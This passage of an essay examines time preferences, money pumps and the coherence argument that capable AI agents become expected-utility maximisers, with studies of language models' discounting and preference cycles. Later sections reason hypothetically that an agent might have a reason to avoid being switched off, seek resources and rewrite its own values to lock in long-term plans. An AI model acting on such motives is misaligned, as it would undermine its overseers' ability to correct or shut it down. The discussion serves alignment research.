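An agent with incomplete preferences gives up very little by doing this. Suppose the agent that can't compare $20,000 in fifteen years with $5,000 next year has traded the first for the second. If a trader then offers $19,900 in fifteen years for the $5,000, the agent refuses because it already gave up $20,000 payable on the same date. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it has none between the $19,900 and the $5,000.

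The policy also defeats Gustafsson's four-offer list, where the agent was supposed to trade its $20,000 for $19,900 to avoid ending up with $4,990 next year. The policy rules out taking the $4,990 after turning down the $5,000. If the agent refuses the first offer, it can therefore expect to end up with the $5,000 or the $20,000 at worst, and it considers neither worse than the $19,900.

The policy never blocks a trade that the agent strictly prefers to make, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it has made no trade for the worse. Suppose the agent holds contract H, and a trader offers a better contract, O. The policy would rule out O only if the agent had turned down some contract T that it prefers to O. By transitivity, it would also prefer T to H, so it would already be holding something worse than an option it had turned down, which the policy prevents.

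The main drawback is that the agent has to remember what it has turned down. Two agents with the same preferences and the same $5,000 contract may also respond differently to a $19,900 offer, because only one of them once held the $20,000.

With a strict cycle, this argument fails. Suppose the subadditive discounter holds $100 due in one month, and a trader makes it three offers in turn, of which it can accept only one: $99 in one month, $120 in nine months and $145 in seventeen. Without the policy, it would accept the $99. With the policy, it refuses the first two offers and then can't accept the third, because it prefers the $120 it has just turned down. It keeps the $100, which is $1 more than it would have had without the policy, but it forgoes a gain of $4.40, because the $145 is worth $104.40 to it.

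Gustafsson makes a similar distinction with his Conservative Approach, which is to keep to a plan unless you prefer to depart from it. This would protect the agent from the four-offer list, because the agent never prefers the $4,990 to the $20,000, but not from a list that exploits cyclic preferences, because there the agent does prefer to depart from its plan.

Gustafsson doesn't think rationality requires the Conservative Approach, even for incomplete preferences. When the last offer arrives, the $5,000 is no longer available, so it is hard to see what would be irrational about taking the $4,990. But an agent can still protect itself by reliably following a policy that rationality permits but doesn't require.

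The policy also prevents exploitation through preference reversals, with the same drawback as for a cycle. In week 4, the hyperbolic discounter would refuse $95 because it had given up $100 due on the same date, even though it would prefer the $95 to its $145 contract.

### Keeping only the consistent part of a preference

An agent with a cycle could instead stop relying on the preferences that cause the trouble. Nishimura (2012), in *The transitive core*, proposes a way to find the others. He asks what a policy maker can safely infer about a person's welfare from intransitive preferences. The transitive core ranks x at least as high as y if, for every option z,

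- whenever z is at least as good as x, z is also at least as good as y, and
- whenever y is at least as good as z, x is also at least as good as z.

The core ranks x above y only when no third option gives evidence against that ranking. It is always transitive but may be incomplete. If the original preferences are complete and transitive, the core leaves them unchanged.

Nishimura proves that this is the only rule that meets six conditions. For example, the rule must never rank x above y if the person strictly prefers y. It must keep every preference that isn't part of a cycle, and it must treat preferences with the same structure in the same way.

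A subadditive discounter choosing among $100 now, $120 in eight months and $145 in sixteen prefers the $100 to the $120. But it also prefers the $145 to the $100 and the $120 to the $145, so the core doesn't rank the $100 above the $120. The other two preferences are excluded for the same reason, which leaves all three rewards unranked in the core. Nishimura argues that this is the cautious answer because the cycle is symmetric, so the preferences themselves give no reason to drop one rather than another. Discounting everything back to today would drop only one preference, but someone has to choose the date to discount to.

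We can also apply the definition to Ok and Masatlioglu's general model. The core ranks (x, s) at least as high as (y, t) exactly when

U(x) ≥ U(y) + φ(t, r) + φ(r, s) for every date r.

The reward x therefore has to win both when the agent compares the two rewards directly and when it compares them through any third date. If the only dates are now, eight months and sixteen months, the core ranks $100 now above any payment of up to $138.89 in sixteen months, and below any payment of $156.25 or more. For amounts in between, it ranks neither above the other, and a suitable payment at eight months creates a cycle over this same range.

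If we include more dates, the core ranks fewer pairs. If the discounter follows Read's formula, it prefers $100 now to $110 in sixteen months, the $110 to $1,250 in fifty years, and the $1,250 to $100 now. These preferences form a cycle, so the core can't rank the $100 above the $110. If payments can arrive at any future date, the core leaves $100 now unranked against every payment between $100 and $156.25 in sixteen months.

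An agent that acted only on its transitive core could safely adopt the refusal policy, because its remaining preferences are transitive. It would never accept $99 in place of $100 on the same date, but it would have no view on many ordinary choices about whether to wait. Acting only on the core also would not prevent preference reversals, since a hyperbolic discounter's preferences are already transitive on any one day.

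### Protection from competing traders

All of these methods require the agent to do something, but competition between traders can protect an agent that does nothing. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) studies Dutch books, which are sequences of trades that leave a consumer with strictly less than they started with. It proves that Dutch books don't occur in a competitive equilibrium, where all traders face the same prices and supply equals demand. A monopolist could still exploit the same consumers.

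Competition among traders can keep a hyperbolic discounter from losing money. Suppose the market lets anyone exchange $100 in week 4 for $145 in week 5, and the agent agrees to this exchange in week 0. In week 4 it would give up the $145 for as little as $72.50, and a monopolist might offer $95. But a trader who paid $95 would earn 53% in a week, compared with the market rate of 45%, so a rival would offer $96. Competition raises the offer to $100, and the agent ends up with what it had at the start. It has still changed its mind, and it doesn't get the $145 it wanted in week 0.

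Laibson and Yariv allow consumers to have any beliefs about their own future behaviour, including false ones. But they assume preferences are time-separable, which means a consumer values a stream of consumption by adding up a separate value for each period. An agent with cyclic preferences has no such values, so their theorem doesn't apply to it. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* replaces this assumption with a condition on how a consumer's tastes change, and reaches a similar conclusion.

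Transaction costs weaken the protection. *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson 2004), an earlier version of the work, concludes that when trading is costly, Dutch books are plausible only if people misjudge their own future behaviour. If each swap in the example cost $1, an agent that didn't foresee its reversal would pay $2 to get its own $100 back, while one that did foresee it would not make the first swap. An agent with cyclic preferences might lose more to such fees, because it could keep finding trades it liked even if every price were fair.

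The theorem also applies only to markets in equilibrium. Gabrieli and Ghosal (2013), in *Non-existence of competitive equilibria with dynamically inconsistent preferences*, show that an equilibrium may not exist, even in a simple three-period economy. A sophisticated consumer may not want more of everything in the first period, because of what their later self would do with it. There may then be no prices at which supply equals demand.

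### The remedies compared

The table includes fixed-date discounting, which changes the agent's preferences, alongside the methods that leave them alone.

| Remedy | Does it stop losses from cycles? | Does it stop losses from reversals? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated choice | Only if the trader gives up after a refusal | Only if refusing the first offer prevents the second | The agent turns down gains that it wants |
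| Binding commitment | Yes, if it covers every trade | Yes, if it covers every trade | The agent pays for the lock and may later regret it |
| Resolute choice | Yes, if the agent can choose a plan | Yes, for offers the plan covers | The agent acts against its current preferences or has to change them |
| Fixed-date discounting | Yes, because it replaces the cycle with a utility function | Yes | The agent's patience depends on the calendar |
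| Choosing from the whole menu | Only with a plan that the agent keeps to | No | The choice depends on options the agent doesn't take |
| Refusing what is worse than something turned down | Yes, but against a strict preference | Yes, but against a strict preference | Little for incomplete preferences, apart from remembering past offers |
| Transitive core with the refusal policy | Yes | Not without acting against a strict preference | The agent can't rank many pairs of rewards |
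| Competition between traders | Not proved | Yes, in equilibrium and without transaction costs | The agent depends on a market it doesn't control |

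## What time preferences do to the coherence argument about AI agents

An agent with incomplete preferences has no utility function, but it can still avoid exploitation by following the refusal policy. This is a problem for the argument that capable AI systems will act as expected-utility maximisers.

### How the argument came to be about AI

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. One is that self-improving systems tend to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. Omohundro's earlier talk, published by Self-Aware Systems (2007), argued that self-improvement tends to remove the weaknesses through which a system could lose resources. Self-improving systems therefore converge on a small class of rational economic agents,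 whether they begin as neural networks, evolutionary algorithms or theorem provers. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) gives circular preferences as the simplest of these weaknesses.

Yudkowsky's example is a diner who pays a cent to swap a slice of mushroom pizza for pineapple, then swaps for free to onion and back to mushroom. He takes this to illustrate a general rule, backed by many theorems, that an agent whose behaviour doesn't fit expected utility must be following a dominated strategy somewhere.

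Time plays no part in this example, because the diner's preferences stay the same and every slice is available immediately. The subadditive discounter can lose money in the same way, but a hyperbolic discounter can't unless time passes between the trades.

### Whether any theorem supports the first premise

The coherence argument's first premise is that agents who don't fit expected utility theory are liable to follow dominated strategies. Thornley examined the theorems that writers on AI cite for this premise and concluded that none of them establishes it.

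- John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem identifies the axioms that preferences must satisfy to fit expected utility. Leonard Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem are of the same kind. None of them concerns dominated strategies.
- Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Cox's theorem is also about beliefs.
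- The complete class theorem connects undominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start.

Money-pump arguments try to derive the axioms from losses, but they need further assumptions. Thornley rejects one of these, that capable agents won't use the refusal policy. This policy protects an agent with incomplete preferences from money pumps without making it act against any of its preferences, and the agent still isn't an expected-utility maximiser. Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so Thornley thinks they are in doubt too.

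In the discussion of Thornley's post, the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah gave a small theorem. Suppose an agent would never pay a positive total for a series of moves between worlds that ends where it began. If the agent would pay to move from world u to world v, and from v to world w, then it must demand payment to move from w back to u. Otherwise, the three moves would cost it a positive amount and leave it where it started.

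Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, and an agent without cycles may still have no utility function. Thornley and Shah then disagreed mainly about wording. Shah thought it unreasonable to expect an informal summary of a theorem to list every assumption, while Thornley thought the completeness assumption was too important to leave out.

Cyclic time preferences don't help Thornley's case. Shah's theorem derives only one condition from avoiding losses, the absence of strict cycles, and the subadditive discounter violates it. The refusal policy also makes this agent act against its preferences. Gaps elsewhere in the agent's preferences wouldn't help, because a trader needs only the preferences in the cycle and the agent's willingness to accept slightly smaller prizes.

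Incomplete time preferences help an agent escape the coherence argument. So do the preferences of an exponential discounter that ignores differences in value of up to 10%, because this agent can avoid losses without acting against any of its preferences, even though it has no utility function.

Another counterexample is an agent that always takes the larger prize and uses the date only to break ties. It would exchange $100 today for $100.01 in a thousand years, but that is an improvement by its own preferences. Those preferences are transitive, so a trader can't money-pump the agent, but they aren't continuous, so no utility function represents them. Similarly, Bales finds that nobody has shown that violating the continuity axiom for risky options leads to a guaranteed loss. At worst, an agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid even the tiniest risk of some bad outcome.

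A hyperbolic discounter can satisfy all the axioms every day, so the first premise gives it no reason to change, but a trader can still take its money. Shah's theorem doesn't cover this agent, because the theorem assumes that the amounts the agent would pay don't change over time. To rule out preference reversals, the coherence argument needs a utility function that stays the same over time, and the axioms for a single moment don't guarantee one.

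### A theorem about final states

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a forum post by John Wentworth, models an agent that moves through a fixed number of steps. At each step, the agent's action and the current state determine the next state. Its goal assigns a value to each possible final state and to nothing that comes before it. Wentworth proves that some policies are optimal only for the trivial goal that values all final states equally.

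Suppose the agent can move from any state to any other at every step, but always stays where it is. For this policy to be optimal, the agent must value X at least as much as Y, because it stays in X when it could move to Y. It also stays in Y when it could move to X, so it must value the two equally. The same holds for every pair, so the policy is optimal only if the agent values all states equally.

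The general proof works backwards from the final states to find the best value the agent can reach from each earlier state. Suppose the agent can move to either X or Y from each of two states, and the policy chooses X from one and Y from the other. If the policy is optimal, the best values reachable from X and Y must be equal, so the final states it reaches from them must be equally valuable. When a chain of such equalities connects every final state, the policy can be optimal only for the trivial goal, which values all final states equally.

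We can apply this to the subadditive discounter by letting the final state be the contract it holds when trading stops. At the last step, it would exchange $100 in one month for $145 in seventeen months, that $145 for $120 in nine months, and that $120 for the original $100. Each contract must therefore be worth at least as much as the one before it in the cycle, so all three must have the same value. This result doesn't require anyone to charge the agent, which Wentworth considers an advantage because critics often object that real agents seldom meet anyone trying to pump them.

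The theorem is less effective against a hyperbolic discounter. The agent in the earlier example swaps $100 in week 4 for $145 in week 5, and later swaps the $145 for $95 in week 4. These choices are optimal for a goal that ranks the $95 highest. To rule that goal out, we must also know that the agent would take the $100 over the $95 if offered a choice between them. The $100 and the $95 must then have equal value, but the $145 could still have a different value.

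Wentworth calls the restriction to final states "load-bearing". If an agent can also receive rewards at earlier steps, every policy is optimal for some non-trivial set of rewards, such as rewards for whatever the agent does at each step. Time preferences concern rewards that arrive on different dates, so the theorem can cover them only if the final state records what arrived and when, as in the example with contracts. The theorem also excludes uncertainty about the current state, which Wentworth says would destroy the proof.

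Wentworth concludes that coherence matters mostly for agents that choose now for the sake of distant results. If a system is incoherent about such results, any utility function that fits its behaviour must be mainly about the short term. A commenter objected that the theorem assumes values over outcomes, which is most of what a coherence argument is supposed to prove, and asked why a superintelligent system should have the kind of utility function that would make it dangerous. Wentworth answered that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave roughly as if it maximised utility over distant results. That may be right, but the conclusion then depends on whether the system has long-term aims, and the theorem doesn't show that it will.

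### Redescribing the agent that goes in circles

Another response to the coherence argument is to deny that the cyclic agent loses anything. The forum post *a confusion about preference orderings* considers an agent that moves from A to B to C and back to A. If these states include everything the agent cares about, it is back where it began, so it can't be worse off. The states in a money pump therefore have to include money. The agent might start in A with $10 and finish in A with $7, which is a loss only because nobody will give it the $3 back.

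The post also argues that such pumps work only on an agent that can't plan, but Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's list of offers works on an agent that accepts the first offer because it has correctly predicted its later choices. A better objection to cycles, from a footnote in the post, is that an agent with cyclic preferences may have nothing to plan for, because its preferences don't rank the possible results from best to worst.

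*On Money-Pump Arguments* adds that a trader can exploit an agent only if the trader distinguishes between options in the same way the agent does. For example, someone who keeps paying to travel around the same circle of cities might value the journeys as well as the destinations.

In 2018, Shah extended this idea to all behaviour. As Grace (2021) restates the argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, even a creature that just twitches on the ground maximises some utility function. We can assign a utility of 1 to whatever it actually does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Bales gives a version that uses time. An agent might pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple again. Its preferences are not cyclic if it values bananas most at time 1, carrots most at time 2 and apples most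 at time 3.

Preferences over dated rewards are harder to excuse this way, because the rewards' descriptions already include the time. In the discussion of the post on preference orderings, a commenter describes someone who likes to wear green at weekends and red on weekdays, and pays a dollar to change shirts every Saturday and Monday. Nobody is exploiting this person. But suppose they have a ticket for a red shirt next Monday, trade it for a yellow-shirt ticket, trade that for a green-shirt ticket, and then pay a dollar to get the red-shirt ticket back. All the tickets are for the same day, so day-to-day changes in what they like to wear can't explain the trades.

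The subadditive discounter's contracts are like these tickets. To call this agent coherent, we would have to suppose that it cares about which contracts it held along the way as well as the payment and its date, which would make its options whole histories.

If we allow this redescription, the coherence argument becomes empty. Every agent's behaviour fits some utility function, so the first premise doesn't apply to anyone, and the conclusion is as true of the twitching creature as of a superintelligent planner. But redescription doesn't show that cycles are safe. It removes the cycle from our description of the agent's preferences, but an agent that started with $100 due in one month still ends up with $89.10 due on the same date.

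Redescription also conflicts with Thornley's objection, which requires that some agents don't fit expected utility. This is partly because Thornley is concerned with the preferences an agent really has, which may contain gaps even if its behaviour fits a utility function, while Bales is concerned only with predicting behaviour. Sobel (2022), in *Cyclical Preferences and World Bayesianism*, draws a related distinction between what an agent would choose from each pair of options and how it actually values them. Sobel argues that a rational agent's pairwise choices can form a cycle, but that preferences based on its actual valuations can't.

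The usual solution is to restrict what the utility function can depend on. Wentworth restricts it to final states, and for dated rewards we could restrict it to prizes and dates. The subadditive discounter is then incoherent again, but anyone who uses the argument to make predictions has to show that real AI systems will care about only these things. Bales suggests looking for evidence in current training methods, or in the possibility that AI systems will tend to have simple goals, neither of which comes from coherence itself.

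### Coherence as a pressure

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but thinks Shah's argument proves less than people assume, because coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without making any kind impossible. An agent's coherence also depends on its internal preferences and beliefs, so an observer can't establish it just by inventing a utility function that fits the agent's behaviour.

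In Grace's example, an AI assistant buys a gym membership for $5 a week, then upgrades to one with morning classes for $7. It then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6 for a membership that seems no better than the $5 one. It might have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it only wants a good membership and to save money, and weighs these aims inconsistently, it has a reason to change its preferences, and its behaviour will change with them.

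Grace expects the agent itself, its designers and competition with other agents to push it toward coherence. The reformed agent will probably resemble the old one, with fewer internal conflicts. If it used to treat a red ball as worth anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls, for example, it might settle on twelve. It is unlikely to develop an unrelated new goal. Because it no longer works against itself, it should also pursue its goals more effectively. Grace doesn't claim that the pressure is strong, and notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

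AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), also by Grace, lists four conditions for an agent to reform without outside help.

- It can detect the incoherence.
- The likely losses are large enough to make fixing it a priority.
- It treats a loss as a reason to change. It could instead decide that losing money is good, because the loss is the result of trades that were each good.
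- It can alter its own preferences.

A cycle over dated rewards could easily fail the first condition. The subadditive discounter's preferences form a cycle only for certain reward amounts, so it might make thousands of choices without encountering one.

Bales is more sceptical about the pressure towards coherence. Company boards can have cyclic preferences because they decide by majority vote, yet they survive in competitive markets. Most real exploitation relies on threats, false information or economic power, and satisfying the axioms of expected utility doesn't protect against these. Satisfying the axioms also takes effort that a system could use for something else, such as learning how financial markets work. If a system distinguishes many possible states of the world, maximising expected utility exactly becomes computationally intractable. Bales therefore predicts only that AI systems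 will move towards approximating expected-utility maximisers, especially where exploitation is likely.

By that standard, hyperbolic discounting is probably under more pressure than cyclic preferences, because a business can profit from preference reversals without studying each customer, while a trader has to find the right dates and amounts to exploit a cycle.

### What a self-modifying agent would change

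Grace and Bales don't work out how this pressure would affect an agent's discounting. The answer below is an inference from the models of time preference, not a published result.

Suppose an agent with the discount function D(t) = 1/(1 + t), with t in weeks, can rewrite itself in week 0. The agent will judge each possible successor by its own week-0 values. The best successor keeps those values, because it will always choose the available reward that the agent now considers best. This successor is a fixed-date discounter with a stable utility function over dated rewards.

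A successor that discounts exponentially would make choices the agent doesn't want. Suppose its discount factor is 5/6 per week, the rate the agent now applies between weeks 4 and 5. The successor would wait from week 0 to week 1 to get $150 instead of $100, though the agent values that $150 at only $75. It would also take $100 in week 99 over $102 in week 100, whereas the agent in week 0 prefers the $102. No constant factor would fix this, because the agent wants its successor to demand double for waiting the first week but only about 1% more for waiting the hundredth.

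Omohundro's prediction that self-improving systems will adopt utility functions therefore holds for this agent. But its utility function depends on when it gained the ability to rewrite itself. If that happened in week 4, the agent would lock in its week-4 values instead. Two identical agents that rewrote themselves in different weeks would permanently disagree about some choices. The agent might also keep postponing the rewrite, because an effort that costs $10 today counts as only $5 if it can wait until next week. It would then lock in a later set of values than it first intended.

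Designers could still push the agent towards exponential discounting. If a company discounts at a constant rate and wants its AI system to make the same choices as its managers, the company has a reason to build in that rate. But this pressure comes from the company's preferences. The agent has no reason to become more patient than it is in week 0, because a more patient successor would accept waits that the agent considers too long.

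Cyclic preferences give an agent much less guidance in choosing a successor. Suppose the subadditive discounter wants a successor with transitive preferences over its three contracts, and is willing to reverse one of its own preferences. Reversing any one of the three would make the ordering transitive, so it has three candidate successors.

| Preference the successor reverses | Successor's ranking, best first | Choice from all three |
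|---|---|---|
| $120 over $145 | $145, $100, $120 | $145 |
| $100 over $120 | $120, $145, $100 | $120 |
| $145 over $100 | $100, $120, $145 | $100 |

If the agent judges its possible successors by what they would choose from all three options, its preferences between them form the same cycle. It prefers the successor that chooses $120 to the one that chooses $145, the one that chooses $145 to the one that chooses $100, and the one that chooses $100 to the one that chooses $120, so no successor is best. The result might depend on which rewrite the agent considers first, since any of the three successors would be content to stay as it is.

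Bales points out that removing a cycle can also lead to losses by the original agent's standards. Suppose the successor discounts everything to month 1, which reverses the original preference for $120 in nine months over $145 in seventeen. The successor would give up the $120 for anything above $133.33 in seventeen months, while the original agent would demand more than $150. If a trader offered $134, the successor would accept, and the original agent would consider the trade a clear loss.

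The agent could avoid choosing among the three by no longer ranking these contracts, as in Nishimura's transitive core. The refusal policy would keep it safe from traders, but its preferences would be incomplete. Cyclic preferences could therefore support Thornley's conclusion indirectly, because an agent can repair a cycle by becoming the kind Thornley describes.

### Seeking resources without a utility function

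The last step of the argument is that an agent with a utility function will be goal-directed and seek resources. Bales explains how this might follow for a system that gets one unit of utility for every chess game it wins, wherever and whenever it wins. More resources and longer survival would let it win more games. But the twitching creature also has a utility function, so having one is not enough to make an agent seek resources.

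An agent without a utility function can still want larger payments and have a reason to avoid being switched off. Every agent in Ok and Masatlioglu's class, including those with cyclic preferences, prefers a larger prize to a smaller one on the same date, and the same prize sooner rather than later. The subadditive discounter can't rank its three contracts consistently, but it would like any of them to pay more. If being switched off meant never receiving a payment, it would also have a reason to avoid being switched off.

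Whether an agent acts on this motive over a long period depends on how steeply it discounts, as well as on the form of its discounting. Suppose an agent owns an asset worth $100 that grows in value by 5% a week. It can sell in any week up to week 100, when the asset would be worth $13,150. The table shows what six agents would receive if they ignored their later choices and what they would receive if they predicted them.

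| Agent | Ignores its later choices | Predicts its later choices |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.5 per week | $100 in week 0 | $100 in week 0 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.99 per week | $13,150 in week 100 | $13,150 in week 100 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.5 per week | $356 in week 26 | $100 in week 0 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.01 per week | $13,150 in week 100 | $13,150 in week 100 |
| Fixed-date version of k = 0.5 | $13,150 in week 100 | $13,150 in week 100 |
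| Cyclic, ignores gaps of one week | $13,150 in week 100 | $100 in week 0 |

The two patient agents, with δ = 0.99 and k = 0.01, both wait until the end, although one discounts exponentially and the other hyperbolically. The exponential agent with δ = 0.5 sells immediately, because the asset would have to double every week to be worth keeping. This agent has a stable utility function but no interest in a plan that takes two years. It might still try to seize resources that would pay off within days.

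In week 0, the steep hyperbolic discounter plans to keep the asset until week 100, when it will be worth $13,150, because it values that future sum at about $258. By week 26 the asset is worth $356, and the agent values the $13,150, now 74 weeks away, at only $346, so it sells. If it had predicted its later choices, it would have sold at the start. It would have known that in week 99 it wouldn't wait until week 100, so in week 98 it wouldn't wait until week 99, and so on back to week 0.

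The cyclic agent, from Ok and Masatlioglu's example, does not mind a one-week wait but strongly dislikes any longer one. If it does not consider its later choices, it waits one more week every time and ends up with as much as the patient exponential discounter, although it has no utility function. A trader could then take much of the money. If the agent predicts its later choices, it sells in week 0, because if it waited, it would not sell until week 2.

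In this example, Grace's prediction that coherence makes agents more goal-directed is correct for the steep hyperbolic discounter. If it rewrote itself to keep its week-0 values, it would hold the asset for all 100 weeks. A designer couldn't rely on steep hyperbolic discounting to keep a self-modifying system's plans short, because the system would have a reason to remove the reversals that interrupt its long-term plans. The exponential agent with δ = 0.5 has no such reason, so it would keep its short horizon even if it could rewrite itself.

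## Time preferences measured in AI systems

We chose the discounting formulas for the agents in the asset example, but researchers have to infer how real AI systems discount by observing their choices. Most have studied large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These researchers have measured how often the models' preferences form cycles and how heavily the models discount later money, but mostly in separate experiments, so cycles among dated rewards are largely unexamined.

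### How often language models' preferences form cycles

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They presented each pair in both orders because some models always pick the same letter when they have no clear preference. They sampled sets of three outcomes and calculated how likely each model's choices were to form a cycle. The probability fell as models became more capable, and it was below 1% for the largest, compared with 25% if each of the three choices were made by tossing a coin.

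A cycle rate below 1% can still leave a trader many cycles to exploit. There are about 20.7 million ways to pick three outcomes from 500, so a rate of 0.1% would mean about 20,000 cycles. Many of these might involve outcomes that the model barely distinguishes and ranks differently from one occasion to the next.

Mazeika and colleagues allowed for this variation by giving each outcome an average utility plus random noise. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether noise could explain the cycles. They asked seven models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than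 the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues tested seven models for strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if a model chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it must choose A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. All seven models violated the condition on every task they attempted, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options fixed. The researchers conclude that no single noisy ranking can explain the results.

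That conclusion holds only if the noise is equally large for every option, which Mazeika and colleagues did not assume. For example, A, B and C could have average utilities of 1.1, 0.1 and 0, with variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the model chooses A over B 84% of the time but A over C only 64% of the time. This violates the strong condition, although the ranking by average utility is transitive. Noise of this kind can't explain the cycle with the athlete, though, because the option with the higher average utility is always chosen more than half the time.

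Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several transitive rankings and answers from different ones on different occasions. Its overall choices can then form a cycle, just as a majority vote can among people who each have transitive preferences. In most cases, a mixture of up to five rankings predicted new choices at least as well as a single ranking. The number of rankings varied widely; for the runaway car, one was enough for Gemma 4 31B, but DeepSeek-R1 14B needed almost five. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated across items.

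A trader could make a model with several rankings lose money even if none of the rankings were cyclic, as with Rabinowicz's married couple. The trader could repeat each offer until the model answered from a ranking that favoured the trade.

Cycles seem more common in some tasks than in others. When models judged which of several long answers to a question was best, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

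*Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes an early experiment in which Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between two goods in four domains, including time. The model averaged over 0.997 in each domain on an index where 1 means that the choices fit a utility function perfectly. In the time domain, the two goods were payments on two dates. The cycles that Ok and Masatlioglu allow require three dates, so this experiment could not have detected them.

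### How heavily they discount later money

In a separate test, Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and an amount between $500 and $30,000 in 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the amount that the model valued as highly as $1,000 now, and plotted a discount curve from these amounts. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, while an exponential one fitted poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale and the exponential fit got worse. The main analysis excluded models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve, so the trend may not apply to language models in general.

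Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the future. But how much weight they give it depends on the steepness of the curve as well as its shape.

The result also doesn't show that the models discount hyperbolically. Every choice included an immediate payment, and subadditive discounting can produce the same curve for such choices. Researchers would need choices between two future payments to distinguish hyperbolic from subadditive discounting.

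Three other studies compared money now with money later: *LLM economicus?* (2024), *EconEvals* (2025), and *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026). The last used the Kirby questionnaire, a standard set of 27 such choices for estimating k in D(t) = 1/(1 + kt).

| Study | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *LLM economicus?* | Up to $1,000 now, or $1,000 in 1 month to 50 years | Every model discounted more steeply than people do |
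| *EconEvals* | $100 now, or more in 1 month to 5 years | Annual rates of 3.8% to 11.4% across 16 models |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | Kirby questionnaire | k below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people |

These results are hard to reconcile. The first study found models less patient than people, while the third found them several times more patient. The questionnaire measures delay in days, so even the third study's models would require roughly $160 to $260 in a year to give up $100 now, while the models in *EconEvals* would accept $104 to $112. The studies tested different models. *EconEvals* also asked each model to choose on behalf of a user, so its low rates may reflect what the models treat as sensible financial advice.

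Researchers also disagree about whether the models' choices are orderly. *EconEvals* scored how closely each model's choices matched those of a perfectly consistent chooser. All but one of the 16 models scored at least 0.80 out of 1, and newer models tended to score higher. Mentioning the user's name made almost no difference across 36 different names. But *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found no orderly pattern in most of the models it tested. Those models weren't consistently more willing to wait when the extra money increased or the delay got shorter.

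A model's discounting may also be easy to change. *EconEvals* told 15 of the models to follow a specified annual interest rate, and each made the correct choice at least 94% of the time. A company that wants its AI system to discount exponentially may therefore only need to state a rate in the prompt, at least for simple choices like these. Rios-Sialer and colleagues instead altered the internal activity of a small model, Qwen3-4B, while it was running. The strongest effective change multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4.

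### Present bias is not a preference reversal

Some of these studies report "present bias", a term economists often associate with abandoning plans. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that step-by-step reasoning increased present bias in a 4-billion-parameter model but made an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. *Artificial Finance* (2025) estimated β and δ, the parameters of quasi-hyperbolic discounting, for seven models and compared them with estimates for people in 53 countries. Most of the models were at the patient end. Four had a δ above 1, which means they preferred to receive the same sum later. Gemini had a median β of 1.13, the opposite of present bias.

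A β below 1, estimated from answers given at one time, doesn't show that a model's preferences will reverse later. Fitting the quasi-hyperbolic formula to the subadditive discounter's factors of 0.8 for eight months and 0.72 for sixteen gives a δ of 0.9 per eight months and a β of about 0.89. That β suggests present bias, but the discounter's preferences never reverse if they are time invariant.

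Choices between two future payments could show whether a model's preferences are stationary. To test time consistency, researchers would also have to ask about the same payments at a later date, as Halevy did with students. This should be easier with a language model, because researchers can change the date in the prompt instead of waiting four weeks. But two separate conversations with different dates are not quite the same as one agent living through the delay, because that agent might remember its plan and have a reason to keep to it.

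Even if a model's preferences did reverse, a trader might gain little. Suppose a model discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.08 per year, so that it values $100 now as much as $108 in a year, a rate within the range that *EconEvals* found. A trader could give the model a little over $106 due in year 5 in exchange for $100 due in year 4, then buy back the later payment in year 4 for a little over $98. The model would lose less than 2%. The earlier agent with D(t) = 1/(1 + t), where t is in weeks, could lose about 40% in the same way.

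### Discounting in reinforcement learning

Some AI systems have a discount function because their designers gave them one. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Many methods estimate the value V(s) of each state s, which is the discounted total of the rewards that the system expects from then on. If the system discounts exponentially, with a factor of γ per step, these values satisfy the Bellman equation:

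V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)].

Here r is the next reward, s′ is the next state, and E is the expected value. The equation lets the system improve its estimate for one state using its estimate for the next, before it has received every later reward.

With hyperbolic discounting, a system can't calculate a state's current value just by multiplying the next step's value by a fixed discount factor γ. If D(t) = 1/(1 + t), with t in steps, a reward two steps away is worth 1/3 of its amount now and will be worth 1/2 after one step, so its current value is 2/3 of its value at the next step. For a reward three steps away, the ratio is 3/4, so no single γ works for both.

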